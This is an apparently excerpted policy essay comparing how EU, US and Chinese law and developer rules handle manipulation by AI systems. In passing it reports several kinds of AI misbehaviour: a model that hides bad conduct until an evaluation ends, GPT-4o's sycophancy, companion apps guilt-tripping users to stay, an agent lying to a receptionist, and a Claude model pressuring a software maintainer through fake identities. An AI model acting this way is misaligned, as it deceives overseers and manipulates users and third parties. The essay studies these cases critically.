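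Consumer law already covers misleading commercial practices. Authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that this buyer would have chosen B. Her case is therefore quite strong, even though the recommendation contains no false statement about boilers.

The Digital Fairness Act would require influencers to label each paid message "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Such labels would also suit a home-repair assistant. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the proposal defines influencer marketing as the work of traders who use "their popularity among their audience", so applying the rule to the assistant would require arguing that it has an audience. The general ban on deceptive interfaces looks easier to apply, if the courts accept that an assistant's advice is part of its interface.

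Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much work to users. That objection applies to any remedy based on labels, including a label disclosing the commission on the boiler.

### Manipulation on a large scale

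The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers some of the political manipulation that Article 5 misses. The code is voluntary and is meant for companies that develop the most capable models. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, companies that adopt it must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

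The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at a large part of the public or at people who make important decisions. This can be done through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A campaign that misled a million voters would count even if no voter lost money, because the definition includes beliefs and the code mentions damage to democratic processes. A single home-repair assistant that hides a commission would not count. It is unclear whether a companion app that separately pressures a million users is "targeting" a large population.

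The code also lists abilities and tendencies that can create such risks and that companies should consider, including a model's ability to manipulate people, its tendency to do so and its ability to recognise a test. Considering both ability and tendency is useful because a model that seldom manipulates anyone may still be very good at it when someone asks it to. But the code leaves much of the method to the companies. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios, which suggests that they had not settled on a standard approach.

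The table shows roughly how the EU rules apply to each category. The entries on consumer law include the proposed changes.

| Category | Article 5 of the AI Act | Consumer law | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and misleading information | If significant harm is likely | If it affects a consumer's decision | If it targets many people or important decision-makers |
| Emotional and social pressure | If significant harm is likely | If it affects a consumer's decision | Unclear for separate private conversations |
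| Flattery and preference change | Possible, but harm and its cause are hard to prove | Mainly if it keeps people buying or using a service | Unclear for separate private conversations |
| Hidden beneficiary | Seldom, because individual losses are often small | Usually, if the beneficiary is commercial | Mainly for political or other large campaigns |
| Pressure on people who are not users | If significant harm is likely | Seldom, because they are not acting as consumers | If they are important decision-makers |
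| Capability concealment | Only if it leads to significant harm to people | No | Yes, through testing |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act protects anyone whose behaviour a system distorts, whether or not they use it. If an AI agent lied to a clinic's receptionist and the delay seriously harmed another patient, the ban could apply because it covers harm to third parties. Consumer law would not help the receptionist, because she was doing her job rather than buying something.

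The European Commission also gives an example close to capability concealment, in which a system detects that it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then resumes its bad conduct. The Commission classifies this as a deceptive technique that the ban may cover if significant harm is likely. The same ban can therefore cover deceiving an evaluator and deceiving a user, although evaluators need different methods to detect each.

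### Whether the law should require harm

Regulators could define illegal manipulation by the method of influence or by the harm it causes. Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires both, so it does not prohibit honest chatbot advice that turns out badly or manipulation that does no significant harm. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a manipulative method should be illegal even without such harm.

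The best argument for requiring harm is that people disagree about what is manipulative but mostly agree that losing one's savings is bad. In DeepMind's experiments, experts and ordinary people disagreed about difficult messages. A company that faces a large fine should be able to tell what the law forbids. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the highest fines in the Act.

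The harm requirement also protects some uses that benefit people. The Commission considers a chatbot legal if it uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit lasts. A rule based only on the technique used might forbid it. However, the example would be more convincing if the smokers had agreed to the techniques. The Commission accepts a subliminal language course because its users know about the method and can refuse it.

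King also includes the outcome in the definition of harmful manipulation, which is exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. By this definition, a chatbot that terrified a man into taking the right heart drug did not harmfully manipulate him. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments King summarises, would say it still wronged him.

Process rules also have practical advantages. A developer can count guilt trips before releasing a model, but users' debt or depression appears only later. Harm is hard to trace to its cause in individual cases. In the DeepMind finance experiments, 65 percent of people changed sides under explicit steering and 35 percent did after reading the cards. Up to 35 of every 65 people who switched under steering might therefore have switched after reading the cards instead. These figures alone can't show that the model more likely than not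 changed any particular person's mind, though they are good evidence that it changed many. This is less of a problem for a regulator than for a victim suing for damages, because Article 5 requires only a plausible link.

An outcome rule also doesn't cover small losses spread over many people. If a companion app's pleas kept a million people a day for 26 seconds longer each, they would lose about 7,200 hours a day in total. While preparing the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission estimated that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal.

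A reasonable compromise would require harm for the largest fines and apply process rules with lighter penalties to everything else. The EU proposal does not quite do this, because the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their turnover for some cross-border breaches, nearly as much as under Article 5, without showing significant harm. The list of banned designs would therefore need to be clear about what companies must avoid. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, which would help it respond to new tactics but leave companies less certain about the rules.

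### Rules in the United States and China

Early US state laws on companion chatbots focus on disclosure and self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it is long. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements on suicide and disclosure. It also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

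Neither law bans apps from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps to avoid rewarding users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but the legislature removed this requirement. An app that reminds users it is an AI could therefore still beg them to stay without breaking either law.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive practices under a general law that does not mention AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something relevant to their decision, and omissions count. The hidden commission on the boiler would probably qualify. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That is difficult to show for a goodbye message, because the user can close the app.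 In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement. Such an order can precede enforcement, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

China's approach deals more directly with attachment. Draft rules published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 would have prohibited providers of human-like AI services from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. Emotional companions would have had to give users an easy way to leave and stop promptly when asked, and users would have received a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Compliance with the exit rule would have been easy to check, but the rule would not have stopped companions from making people want to come back.

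### Developers' rules on misuse

Developers' policies deal with two problems. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to manipulate others, for example by having it write thousands of scam messages. The other is the model's own conduct, as when it guilt-trips a user without anyone asking it to. Policies must control what people can do with the model to address the first problem, and shape what the model does by default to address the second.

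Large developers address severe misuse mostly in safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary.

Google DeepMind's framework has a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which King describes as exploratory. A model reaches this level if, without safeguards, people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could cause severe harm. DeepMind based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro for this risk on its persuasion experiments.

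A threshold of this kind would miss much ordinary manipulation. A model that is not persuasive enough to reach it could still plead with every user who says goodbye. DeepMind's researchers also measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics. This is more relevant to such cases, but a low rate would not show that scammers couldn't use the model to manipulate people.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This approach may suit risks that come from many small interactions, which a single capability threshold measures poorly. However, a sharp rise in a model's persuasive ability does not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards. That seems a significant drawback, given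 how far AI models outperformed professional persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Developers' rules on their models' own conduct

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models' behaviour, tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The rule concerns how models influence users, so it covers true but misleading statements that a ban on falsehoods would allow. The Model Spec also tells models not to be sycophantic.

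Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. For example, it could tell a donor that their donation feeds a dog, but should not use the dog to shame them into continuing to give. The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Hiding a commission would very likely fail this test.

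Operators can restrict what Claude talks about, but may not turn it against its users, for instance through false urgency or threats. An operator who wants to keep a companion app's users online has a motive to ask for such tactics. The constitution's honesty rules apply to what Claude asserts, so they do not forbid it from helping with research on manipulation. Whether Claude should write a manipulative message for someone else is a question about misuse and depends on the likely harm.

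These rules cover more than the law does, including harmless attempts, private conversations and people who are not consumers. But no regulator has to enforce them, and a developer can change them. Training may also fail to instil them. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, although Anthropic's constitution calls for honesty towards people outside the conversation. Publishing the rules does make such failures easier to identify, because outsiders can test the models against them.
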